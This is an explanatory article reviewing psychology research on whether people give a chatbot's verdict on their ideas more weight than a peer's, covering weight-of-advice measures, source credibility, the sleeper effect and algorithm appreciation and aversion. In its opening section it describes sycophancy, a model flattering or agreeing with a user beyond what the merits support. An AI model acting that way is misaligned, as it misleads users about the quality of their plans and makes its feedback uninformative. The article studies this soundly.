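# Do people give more weight to an AI's judgment of their ideas than to a peer's?

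## What it means to give an AI's judgment more weight

People now ask AI chatbots whether an idea, a draft or a decision is any good, as they used to ask colleagues, friends and teachers. The answer is a verdict, meaning a judgment of how good or correct something is. Today's chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text. For decades before LLMs existed, psychologists studied how people respond to one another's advice, and other researchers studied how people respond to advice from simpler programs. Their methods and terms help with the newer question of whether people give a machine's verdict more weight than the same verdict from a person like themselves.

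Suppose a baker shows a colleague her business plan for a second shop, and the colleague tells her, "This is strong." That evening she pastes the plan into a chatbot, and the reply opens with the same three words. If the chatbot's reply sways her more, at least four things could explain why, and they usually occur together.

People may give an AI's judgment more weight because of the name of the source. A baker who asks an AI about her business plan may believe that it has absorbed thousands of others and has no reason to spare her feelings. Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy an audience believes a source to be, and perceived expertise is the competence people attribute to it, whether or not it has any. If the same reply would have moved her less under a colleague's name, the difference is a label effect. Descriptions of advisers in general affect how far people follow their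 advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good.

But the colleague wrote only three words, while the chatbot wrote a page about rent, footfall and the margin on bread. A colleague who had written the same page might have influenced the baker just as much. A change in influence that comes from the words themselves, regardless of who is named as the source, is called a content effect. Chatbots do tend to supply more of the content that persuades people. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLM advisers shared more facts than human advisers and justified their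 recommendations more often.

The chatbot's track record can also give her a reason to listen to it. If it caught a mistake in her tax return last spring, that is a better reason to trust it about tax than about bakeries. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that human advisers' reputations form quickly and that a good one may be easier to lose than to gain. Research on chatbots has mostly left out track records. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that persuasion studies tend to give people one short exchange with an anonymous LLM, whereas in daily life people return to the same service repeatedly.

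The baker also wanted the plan to be good. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people give too much weight to opinions that confirm what they already believe. The colleague and the chatbot both confirmed her hopes by saying "this is strong", but the chatbot's verdict came with a page of text. If that page repeats her own favourite argument for the corner site, the chatbot has agreed with her more thoroughly than the colleague did. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user beyond what the merits support, also makes the praise less informative. If a chatbot calls nearly every plan strong, the baker has learned almost nothing about hers.

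The cause matters because the remedies differ. A warning that chatbots make mistakes might weaken a label effect, but it would do little to counter a persuasive page of argument and would be the wrong remedy for justified trust in the chatbot. Sycophancy calls for a change in the model. To tell the causes apart, researchers try to vary one and hold the others constant. They keep the text and change the name of its source, keep the name and rewrite the text, or let people watch an adviser succeed or fail before it gives the advice being studied.

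### Measuring how far someone moves

Much of the research on advice uses a design called the judge-advisor system. A participant, the "judge", estimates something uncertain, sees an advisor's estimate of it, and then answers again. The judge can keep the first estimate, adopt the advisor's, or give any other number. Researchers often pay for accurate final answers to give the judge a reason to use good advice.

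Say the question is how many customers the new shop will serve on its first Saturday. The baker guesses 40. The advice is 100. She thinks again and answers 55. Her weight of advice is the share of the distance from her first estimate to the advice that she covered:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial) = (55 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 15 / 60 = 0.25

A weight of 0 would mean she kept her 40, a weight of 0.5 would mean she settled on 70, the midpoint, and a weight of 1 would mean she switched to 100. Rearranged, the same formula gives her final answer as a weighted average of her own number and the adviser's: 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 100 = 55.

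To measure a label effect, a researcher gives the same number, such as 100, to two randomly formed groups as advice. One group is told that an algorithm produced it and the other that people did, and the researcher compares how much weight each group gives it on average. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) and *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) both used this method. Since both groups see the same number, its quality cannot explain a difference between them.

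The ratio can't measure the effect of agreement, which is most of what a flattering adviser has to offer. If the adviser had also guessed 40, the denominator would be zero and the weight would be undefined, even if the baker became much surer of her guess. Near-agreement is a problem too, since with advice of 42, a move from 40 to 44 gives a weight of 2. Researchers therefore trim their data. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), for instance, excludes cases where the advice and first forecast are less than five units apart, and limits the remaining ratios to the range from 0 to 1.

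Trimming can also distort results. A judge who moves away from the advice, dropping from 40 to 30, has a weight of about −0.17. The usual practice changes that to 0, the same score as a judge who ignored the adviser. Bailey and colleagues warn that this biases results towards finding that people take advice, although the distortion is generally small because most final answers fall between the judge's first estimate and the adviser's.

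An average weight can also hide differences between people. Soll and Larrick (2009) noted that people tend either to pick one of the two estimates or to average them. A mean weight of 0.25 might come from a group in which everyone moved a quarter of the way, or from one in which three people in four ignored the adviser and the fourth adopted the adviser's estimate. The weight also doesn't show whether moving made the estimate more accurate. The baker's revision doubles her error from 5 to 10 if 45 customers turn up, but cuts it from 50 to 35 if 90 do.

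Studies of verdicts like "This is strong" need another measure because these verdicts aren't numbers. The simplest method is to have people rate their own idea before and after the feedback. For example, the baker gives her plan 6 out of 10, then 8 after reading the reply. Jones and colleagues describe this as the typical approach in research on persuasion by LLMs, where participants state how strongly they agree with a claim before and after talking to the model. For yes-or-no questions, researchers can count how many people switch answers and track changes in confidence, which picks up some of the agreement that the ratio misses. Participants in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) predicted one of two outcomes and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, both before and after the AI's advice.

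We can't calculate the weight of advice from the baker's two-point shift alone, because we don't know how far the advice was from her initial rating of 6. If the chatbot had rated the plan 9, the weight would be two thirds. The baker might also like her plan better merely because she reread it, so a careful study includes a group that gets no feedback. To isolate the effect of the label, it needs another group that reads the same reply under a colleague's name. Ratings have other limits too. A plan that starts at 9 has little room to rise, and raising a rating doesn't commit the baker to spending money, as signing a lease would.

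### Why people usually move less than halfway

The baker's 0.25 is on the low side, but people commonly err in the same direction. Bailey and colleagues put the average weight given to advice at 0.39, across 346 results from 17,296 participants, and their checks for missing unpublished studies suggest the true figure may be lower. Researchers call this egocentric discounting, which means giving one's own estimate more weight than someone else's, even with no good reason to think it better.

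The benchmark behind that complaint is a weight of one half. When two people are about equally good at a task and make their errors independently, averaging their estimates cancels some of the errors. If 60 customers come that day, the baker's estimate of 40 is off by 20 and the adviser's estimate of 100 is off by 40, but their average of 70 is off by only 10. The errors do not always fall on opposite sides of the truth, but over many questions they do so often enough that averaging improves accuracy.

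Yaniv and Kleinberger argued that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but cannot see the adviser's. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists anchoring, the habit of staying close to the number one started from, as another possible cause. Ignorance about the adviser cannot fully explain the discounting, because Zonca and colleagues found that people still leaned too heavily on their own judgments after the researchers told them how accurate they and the adviser were. But if hidden reasons are even part of the cause, a chatbot has an advantage over a hurried colleague because it will write out reasons for its verdict at any length the baker likes, and that advantage has little to do with its being a machine.

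### Terms for trust and distrust of machines

Algorithm appreciation, a term from Logg and colleagues, means giving more weight to advice because it is said to come from an algorithm. Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm less weight than a person who is no more accurate. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) mainly examines what happens after people see an algorithm make mistakes, but later writers have often wrongly cited it as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms. The same person can show both appreciation and aversion, relying on a program until its first visible error and then abandoning it. Studies have found both, and *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review in *Psychological Bulletin*, is an attempt to reconcile them.

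Automation bias means accepting an automated output instead of checking available evidence that contradicts it. Some writers use the term more loosely. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), for example, uses it to mean trusting a system completely without checking its outcomes. The stricter sense is useful because it requires contradicting evidence. If the baker accepts the chatbot's "this is strong" without opening the spreadsheet that shows her rent exceeds her takings, she shows automation bias. If the figures are sound and she checks them before agreeing with the chatbot, she shows no bias, even if she ends up with the same rating.

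Algorithm appreciation may stem partly from the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are objective and precise. This shortcut lets people judge a source without examining what it has produced. S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher, told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2026) that people think of machines as accurate, unbiased and unable to gossip behind their backs.

The shortcut can also count against machines. *Machine heuristic* (2024), which sets out a scale for measuring the belief, found that survey participants associated machines with "rigid" and "superfluous" as well as with "expert" and "fair". *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates a positive machine heuristic from a negative one, the belief that an algorithm lacks human subjective judgment. People differ in which they apply. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust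 in AI?* (2024) found that people who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive about machines.

People also accept AI more readily for work that looks like calculation or prediction than for moral evaluation, according to research collected in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026). The margins in the baker's business plan look like arithmetic, but whether the neighbourhood will like rye bread looks like a matter of taste, so it is hard to guess whether she will assume an AI is well or poorly suited to judging the whole plan. She may not assume either, as Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, raise the possibility that people now notice whether a source is human or AI without letting it change their evaluation.

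### Why a peer is the right comparison

People discount nearly everybody's advice in favour of their own view. If the baker holds to her 40 against a program's 100, she may distrust programs, or she may only be attached to her own number. Logg and colleagues argue that some of the earlier evidence for algorithm aversion mixed up the two. Comparing the program with another adviser, instead of with the baker herself, avoids this problem because her attachment to her own number would lead her to discount both.

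A specialist would make an awkward second adviser because it is unclear how much weight a person should give a single expert's judgment. If the adviser is a peer who knows about as much as the person does, a weight of one half can serve as the benchmark. Researchers still have to specify which peer they mean. Bogert and colleagues compared an algorithm with the average guess of 5,000 people, and such an average is usually more accurate than one colleague's guess.

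Suppose the baker gives her colleague's forecasts a weight of 0.3 and the chatbot's 0.45. This isn't necessarily a mistake. If the chatbot forecasts better than the colleague, some difference in weight is justified. If the two forecast equally well, and about as well as she does, 0.45 is closer to the benchmark than 0.3, and she is giving her colleague too little weight. Giving a source more weight is an error only when the weight exceeds what the source's accuracy supports, which depends on the gap in ability between judge and adviser. *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* examines this gap.

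People seldom know that gap, and they appear to go by the adviser's reputation instead. When Bailey and colleagues tested several influences together, only the description of the adviser's quality had an effect of its own. But they left the advice's real accuracy out of that test because they could code it for just 35% of their results, so people may also respond to how good the advice is. The baker can check a forecast of Saturday's customers within days, but it may take years to learn whether the plan was strong, and she will never find out if she drops it on somebody's advice.

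## The same message from a credible or a doubtful source

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested whether readers respond differently to the same message when it carries a different name. History students at Yale each read a booklet of four short articles on disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine and whether television would close cinemas. Each article ended with the name of its supposed source. For the submarine article, some students saw the name of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and others saw *Pravda*, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist Party.

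Five days earlier, the students had given their views on the four questions and rated a long list of sources in what looked like an unrelated opinion survey. About 94% rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and about 1% said the same of *Pravda*. Each article had one version arguing yes and another arguing no from much the same facts. Either source could appear under either version, so the students couldn't guess the conclusion from the name.

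Sixty-one students attended all three sessions, which gave 244 readings to analyse. Hovland and Weiss counted the cases in which a student moved towards the article's conclusion and subtracted those in which a student moved away. The net figure was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The gap varied a good deal by topic. For submarines, the figures were 36% for the trusted source and zero for the distrusted one, but for cinemas a gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine (16.7% against 12.9%). Each of these topic figures is based on only about 30 readers, so the averages deserve more weight.

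The students took in about as much from articles by distrusted sources as from those by trusted ones, scoring 3.26 and 3.36 on a four-question quiz. But the source's name affected whether they accepted the conclusion.

Hovland and Weiss had no group that read the articles without a named source. They noted in a footnote that they therefore couldn't tell whether the trusted sources had made the articles more persuasive or the distrusted sources had made them less persuasive.

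### Four weeks later

The students answered the same questions again four weeks later, without warning. Agreement with the trusted sources had dropped by 10.7 percentage points, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4. The net changes were now 12.3% for the trusted sources and 14.0% for the distrusted ones, so the sources' names no longer made any visible difference.

Hovland and two other colleagues had already described such delayed gains, which they called the sleeper effect. He and Weiss preferred the explanation that people still remember a claim after they stop connecting it with its source. This could happen without their forgetting the source. Among students who had disagreed with a distrusted source, 55% could still name it after four weeks, down from 93% on the day. But when someone asked their opinion of atomic submarines, *Pravda* no longer came to mind as a reason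 for doubt.

The experiment is better evidence that the difference between sources fades than that distrusted messages become more persuasive. The statistical test compared the change for trusted sources with the change for distrusted ones. The two changes were 18.1 points apart, and more than half of that difference came from trusted sources losing support. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled the available experiments and found that persuasion grew over time when both the arguments and the reason for doubting them had made a strong impression at first. It grew more when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason for doubt after reading it. A disclaimer under a chatbot's reply also comes after the message, but probably few such disclaimers make a strong impression.

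*How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2017) describes a sleeper effect in which weak messages from credible sources also become more persuasive over time. In a month, the baker might remember that a knowledgeable source approved of her second shop but forget how weak its reasons were.

### Competent but not trusted

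The Yale students rated trustworthiness, but the sources also differed in expertise. Readers doubted *Pravda*'s honesty, though it could presumably have found somebody who understood submarines. A film-gossip columnist may be honest and still know little about the economics of cinemas. People could easily rate an AI high on knowledge but low on integrity, and then it isn't obvious how persuasive it should be.

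In *Dissociated Responses to AI* (Aydin and Malle, 2024), participants read about a prisoner seeking parole or a defendant pleading insanity, and marked which decision they supported on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read an argument for one side and marked the scale again. The argument was attributed to either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor" and was otherwise identical. In the first study, with 196 people, the argument for parole raised support for parole by 5.1 points, and the argument against lowered it by 8.9. The shifts in the insanity case were of similar size. The AI label made no significant difference in either case, though for the insanity plea the data were too weak to rule one out.

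People nevertheless thought less of the AI. In the insanity case, they gave the AI an average approval rating of 49 out of 100 for its advice, compared with 59 for the human. In a second study, the two advisers argued opposite sides of one case, and people also rated their trust in each adviser from 0 to 5. The AI scored slightly below the human on competence and reliability (3.14 against 3.47) and further below on sincerity, ethics and goodwill (2.54 against 3.48). The two advisers were again equally persuasive, and how much people trusted an adviser had no detectable relation to how much they changed their opinion.

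People who say they don't trust AI may still change their minds when it gives them an argument. However, Aydin and Malle had chosen arguments that people found convincing, and participants faced no consequences for getting the case wrong. The label might have mattered more if the arguments had been weak.

### When expertise works as a shortcut

Whether people rely on the source or on the arguments depends partly on what they have at stake. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recording that proposed a new hurdle for final-year students, a comprehensive exam that they would have to pass before graduating. The experiment varied three things independently:

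- *Personal relevance.* Half the students learned that the university might make the change the following year, which would catch them. For the rest it was ten years off.
- *Expertise.* The recording drew on a report by either a local high-school class or the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor.
- *Argument quality.* The strong version offered statistics, such as improved test scores at universities that had introduced the exam. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, including a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job.

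The same man read both versions, which were equally long and had eight arguments each. The scores below are the students' average attitudes to the exam in standardised units, where higher means more favourable. A separate group of 18 students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|
| Exam next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Exam next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
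| Exam in ten years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Exam in ten years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

The source of the report made little difference to students who faced the exam themselves. They found strong arguments as persuasive from schoolchildren as from the Carnegie Commission, and weak arguments unpersuasive even from the commission. For students who would have left long before the exam began, weak arguments from the commission were more persuasive than strong arguments from the schoolchildren, although that particular difference could be due to chance.

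Petty and Cacioppo explained this with two routes to persuasion. People either think through the arguments (the central route) or rely on a cue, such as the author's expertise (the peripheral route). This account became known as the elaboration likelihood model, where "elaboration" means thinking about the arguments. Relying on a cue is often sensible, since nobody has time to examine every claim about subjects that don't affect them.

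Aydin and Malle's results don't fully fit this account. Their participants had no stake in the parole hearing, so the source should have influenced them, but it didn't. Perhaps this was because the AI and the human seemed nearly equal in competence, the part of credibility that the Missouri experiment varied.

### Judging one's own idea

The baker's plan is highly relevant to her. If she means to borrow against her house, she has good reason to read the chatbot's page closely. The Missouri results suggest that the chatbot's supposed expertise should then have little influence on her.

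But the baker may be unable to judge what she reads. The students could see without training that a friend's good job is poor evidence for an exam, and Petty and colleagues had picked the weak arguments because people readily found objections to them. If the chatbot tells the baker that corner sites draw a third more passers-by, she may have no idea whether that is true or whether it matters for bread. Petty and colleagues treated motivation and ability as separate requirements for the central route. In *Access to Attitude Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) found that people who could recall relevant information used it to criticise a message and changed their attitudes little. People who could recall less relied more on outside cues and changed their attitudes more. A first-time shop owner may therefore care a great deal about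 the answer and still rely on how expert the adviser seems.

Cues can also come from the text itself. In an experiment by Chaiken (1980), highly involved participants changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them. Petty and colleagues objected that this need not mean the participants read carefully, because a person can notice that there are six arguments without weighing any of them. A chatbot's long list of reasons could impress the baker in the same way.

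Good arguments also make their author look more qualified. When the Missouri students rated the speaker's qualifications on an 11-point scale, the Carnegie Commission's name raised the rating from 5.7 to 6.8, while strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. A well-argued page may therefore raise the baker's opinion of a chatbot's expertise more than any prior belief about AI would, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the content in everyday use.

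These experiments also differ from a request for feedback because the Missouri recording argued for something students disliked, while praise for one's own plan is welcome. Hovland and Weiss asked their students whether the facts in each article justified its conclusion. When the article agreed with what the student already thought, 72% said yes for a trusted source and 51% for a distrusted one. When it disagreed, the figures were 50% and 37%. Students therefore considered the conclusion justified about as often when a distrusted source agreed with them as when a trusted source disagreed. If that carries over to chatbots, doubts about an AI's credibility will protect people least when the AI tells them what they hoped to hear.

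### Telling people that ChatGPT is against them

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, applied the old design to a live chatbot. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), which they instructed to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

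Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw only a waiting screen. Another quarter read a general caution that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to balance them, and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not final authorities. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. One of these groups also read accurate information about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans about his donation to Joe Biden's re-election campaign.

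Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4. After the conversation, agreement fell by 1.20 points in the group without a warning, by 0.93 in the group that read about the training data, and by 0.86 in the group that also read about Altman. The warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%, with a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. The share of people who gave up the belief entirely fell from 34.4% without a warning to 22.1% with the stronger warning.

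The general caution had no measurable effect. It resembles the reminders AI companies already attach to their chatbots, so those reminders may do little to make people more careful. The warnings that worked gave people a specific reason to think this adviser was working against their side.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that participants given the stronger warning wrote more than the others and argued more. If they had been using credibility as a shortcut, they should have put in less effort and dismissed ChatGPT. The warning seems instead to have changed how they treated the arguments, which is not the peripheral route. Its effect also didn't depend on how much people said they knew about the topic, although Wood and colleagues' findings suggest it should have been larger for those who knew little. This is only a mild surprise, because self-reported knowledge is a rough measure.

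Even with the stronger warning, ChatGPT shifted opinion more than two thirds as much as it did without one. The model and its instructions were the same in every group, so the difference shows that part of ChatGPT's influence depends on what people believe about it. The experiment had no human adviser, so we don't know whether a person accused of the same bias would have lost more influence.

The warnings' 28% effect doesn't show that making ChatGPT seem more expert would add a similar amount. The warnings were about its neutrality and gave people no particular reason to doubt its knowledge of economics. They also drew on party loyalty, and praise for a machine's expertise would have no obvious equivalent to draw on. People who already think ChatGPT knows economics also have little room to think better of it. The only way to learn the effect of raising an AI's standing is to test it directly.

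### Telling people that an AI is good

Stating a source's accuracy is one way to raise its credibility. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a computer model's prediction, and could then change their own. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. Everyone saw the same predictions, because the researchers had built four models with the stated accuracies and chosen cases on which all four agreed.

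People who read a figure of 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often than the rest, while those who read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who saw no figure. Including a group without a figure made it possible to answer the question Hovland and Weiss had to leave open, at least for this task. A high figure increased the model's influence, and a mediocre one didn't measurably reduce it. People may have assumed from the start that a model of unknown quality was mediocre, or they may have ignored figures that didn't impress them. Offering some participants ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

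The effect was still modest. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched, and about 1.4% once they had seen how the model performed on the first 20 cases. When a model had been right on only 55% of those cases, a stated accuracy of 90% no longer gave it a detectable advantage over one of 60%. In a further experiment, 90% still had an advantage over 50%, so the stated figure kept some influence even after people had seen the model perform poorly.

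Taking account of a true accuracy figure is reasonable, and an experiment like this doesn't show that people are gullible. But they may not use the figure well. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) explained a system's accuracy through familiar comparisons. This helped people understand the figure but did not necessarily lead them to rely on the system more appropriately.

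A description of an adviser, like a number, can change how much weight people give its advice. In *Who is the Expert?*, Hou and Jung (2021) gave people advice on questions such as how many of 100 people would find one painting more creative than another. The advice was always the person's own first answer plus or minus 6 to 9, whatever its supposed source. In one experiment the advisers were an AI with a futuristic name and an ordinary online worker, and people were told that each had outscored most earlier participants. People gave the AI a weight of 0.57 and the worker 0.45. In the next experiment the human advice came from a group of experts with years of experience, and the algorithm only combined the answers of several online workers. This time people gave the algorithm a weight of 0.45 and the experts 0.58.

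Ratings of each adviser's expertise statistically accounted for the difference in both experiments. But people gave those ratings after using the advice, so some may have rated an adviser highly because they had just followed it. The samples were also small: after Hou and Jung discarded careless or unusable responses, 47 of 120 people remained in one experiment and 36 of 120 in the other.

Their third experiment, with 129 usable participants, compared six descriptions and is the most informative about peers. The weights for the three machines were similar: 0.51 for the combined-answers algorithm, 0.56 for "a computer" picked at random from an earlier experiment, and 0.61 for the high-scoring AI. None of those differences was statistically reliable. The weights for humans varied more, from 0.41 for the high-scoring worker and 0.44 for a randomly picked person to 0.69 for the experts. After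 correction for the number of comparisons, only the differences between the experts and the two ordinary people remained statistically reliable. Praising the machine made little difference to its weight, while the description of the human mattered more. If the baker listens to her chatbot more than to her colleague, a low opinion of colleagues may explain this as much as a high opinion of AI does.

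## Number estimates with advice labelled as an algorithm's or a person's

Hou and Jung described their advisers in flattering or unflattering terms. In earlier experiments, Logg and colleagues said as little as possible about the advisers, to test the effect of the word "algorithm" without any praise. Most of these experiments used the judge-advisor system and measured the weight of advice.

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 people in an older study and one pound below his actual weight. Some read that it was the average estimate of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had run calculations on earlier participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm. People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought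 an algorithm had produced it and 0.30 when they thought people had. After seeing the advice, the algorithm group's confidence that they were within ten pounds of the answer rose by 8.6 points out of 100, compared with 4.5 points in the other group.

The next two experiments used questions that seem less suited to calculation. In one, people forecast where ten songs would rank in that week's Billboard Hot 100 music chart. In the other, they read about Julia or Mike, saw a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny Julia or Mike would find this person and how much the two would enjoy dinner together. Two later experiments again asked people to judge others from pictures, but attributed the human advice to a single person.

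| Task | Participants | Human source | Weight with algorithm label | Weight with human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | Average of earlier participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song rankings | 215 | 275 other participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A man's weight, new sample | 102 | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Estimate from a picture | 671 | One person picked at random from 314 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

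The label made a difference of between 0.10 and 0.16 every time. The difference was about as large for romantic attraction as for body weight, even though people might doubt that an algorithm understands attraction. The last two rows are the most relevant to the baker because in them the human adviser is one ordinary peer, like her colleague.

But these participants may not have pictured anything like a chatbot. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people what an algorithm was, 42% described mathematics, an equation or a calculation, and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure. A calculated number may seem more objective than a chatbot's opinion of an idea for a bakery.

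The results of the dating experiment surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues showed its materials to 119 academic researchers, many of them reached through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgment and decision making. The researchers were offered a chance of a $100 bonus for accurate predictions. On average, they expected people to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's. Senior researchers' predictions were no more accurate than graduate students'.

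In the experiment with 671 people, participants showed appreciation in this sense, giving the algorithm more weight than the person, but still far less than its accuracy justified. They knew that the human advice was one person's guess and that the algorithm had drawn on the guesses of 314 people. The benchmark weight for a single peer's advice is one half, and participants fell 0.26 short of it. For the algorithm, the ideal weight is close to 1, because an average of 314 guesses is much more accurate than one person's guess, and participants fell 0.66 short of that.

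### Choosing between the algorithm and oneself

In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told 403 people they would estimate a US state's rank by number of departing airline passengers. Before seeing any data about the state, each person chose which estimate would determine their bonus of up to $1. Some chose between a statistical model's estimate and another participant's, and 88% of them picked the model's. The rest chose between the model's estimate and their own, and 66% picked the model's.

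The 88% reflects more than the label, because participants had read that the model was sophisticated and built by experienced transportation analysts, while the alternative was another participant's estimate. Betting on the model was a reasonable judgment about quality. The drop from 88% to 66% is more informative, since both groups read the same description of the model and were about equally confident in it. On a five-point scale, people rated their confidence in their own estimate at 2.86 and in another participant's at 2.53. Despite this small difference, they were nearly three times as likely to bet on their own estimate over the model's as to bet on another participant's.

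Choosing between an algorithm's estimate and one's own is the closest of these comparisons to asking for a verdict on one's own idea. The baker already has a view of her plan, so she weighs the chatbot's reply against her own judgment as well as her colleague's. She is probably more attached to her view than these participants were to theirs, because they hadn't yet made an estimate when they chose, and few of them can have cared about airline passengers.

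Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 301 online participants and 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. One question was again about the man's weight. The others were about the probability of an event, such as Britain formally starting its exit from the European Union before July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's, but the professionals relied more on their own judgment and gave little weight to advice with either label.

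This made their forecasts less accurate. The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, a measure of error that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. If someone gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. The two groups scored about equally well when the advice was labelled as a person's. When it was labelled as an algorithm's, the online participants scored better than the professionals because they followed the advice more closely. They scored better even though one of the three pieces of advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to an event that then happened. The two groups differed in more than expertise (67 of the 70 professionals were men, for instance), so the experiment can't prove that expertise was the cause. Logg and colleagues suggest that expertise may help explain why doctors and pilots resist algorithmic advice.

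### Seeing the algorithm make mistakes

The researchers who guessed wrong about the dating experiment were probably thinking of a paper by Dietvorst and colleagues. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played the role of business school admissions officers. They used details such as test scores, interview quality and work experience to forecast how successful real past students had been, as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model also made forecasts for these students.

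Dietvorst and colleagues varied what people saw before choosing between their own forecasts and a model's. One group made 15 forecasts about students and learned the true outcomes. A second group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the outcomes, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose which forecasts would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentile points of the truth.

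The model was only modestly better than the participants, missing by 23 points on average in the practice round while they missed by 27. In the paid round, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to rely on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it do better than they did.

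In two further studies, people ranked states by airline passengers, and their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model perform also made people less likely to choose it here, though in the smaller study the drop wasn't statistically reliable among those who had seen the model do better. In the last study, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts about the business students and another person's. They were also less likely to choose the model after seeing its errors, so pride in one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation. Pride may still play some part, since people bet on the model more often when the alternative was another participant's forecasts than when it was their own. Logg and colleagues later found the same difference.

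Seeing a forecaster's errors lowered people's confidence more consistently when the forecaster was a model than when it was a human. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a human's forecasts reliably lowered confidence in the human in only one.

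High expectations of machines may partly explain why only the model lost people's confidence, but people also expected too much of themselves. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, when the true figure was about 2. Experience roughly halved both expectations, to 15 for the model and 8 for themselves. Participants also thought that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which might make a human's error seem easier to fix.

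Confidence didn't fully explain the choice. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model's forecasts.

### Why the two findings are compatible

Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues never learned how accurate the algorithm was. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the comparable group skipped the practice round, and its members either preferred the model or were about evenly split. Logg and colleagues borrowed the airline task from those studies and used only the condition without practice. The two sets of experiments therefore agree where their conditions match. People tend to start out favouring an algorithm over a peer, but they can lose that preference when they see the algorithm make mistakes.

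The two teams also measured different things. Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose one forecaster for all the paid rounds, so anyone who slightly preferred their own judgment had to give up the model. The other team used the weight of advice, which also measures partial influence.

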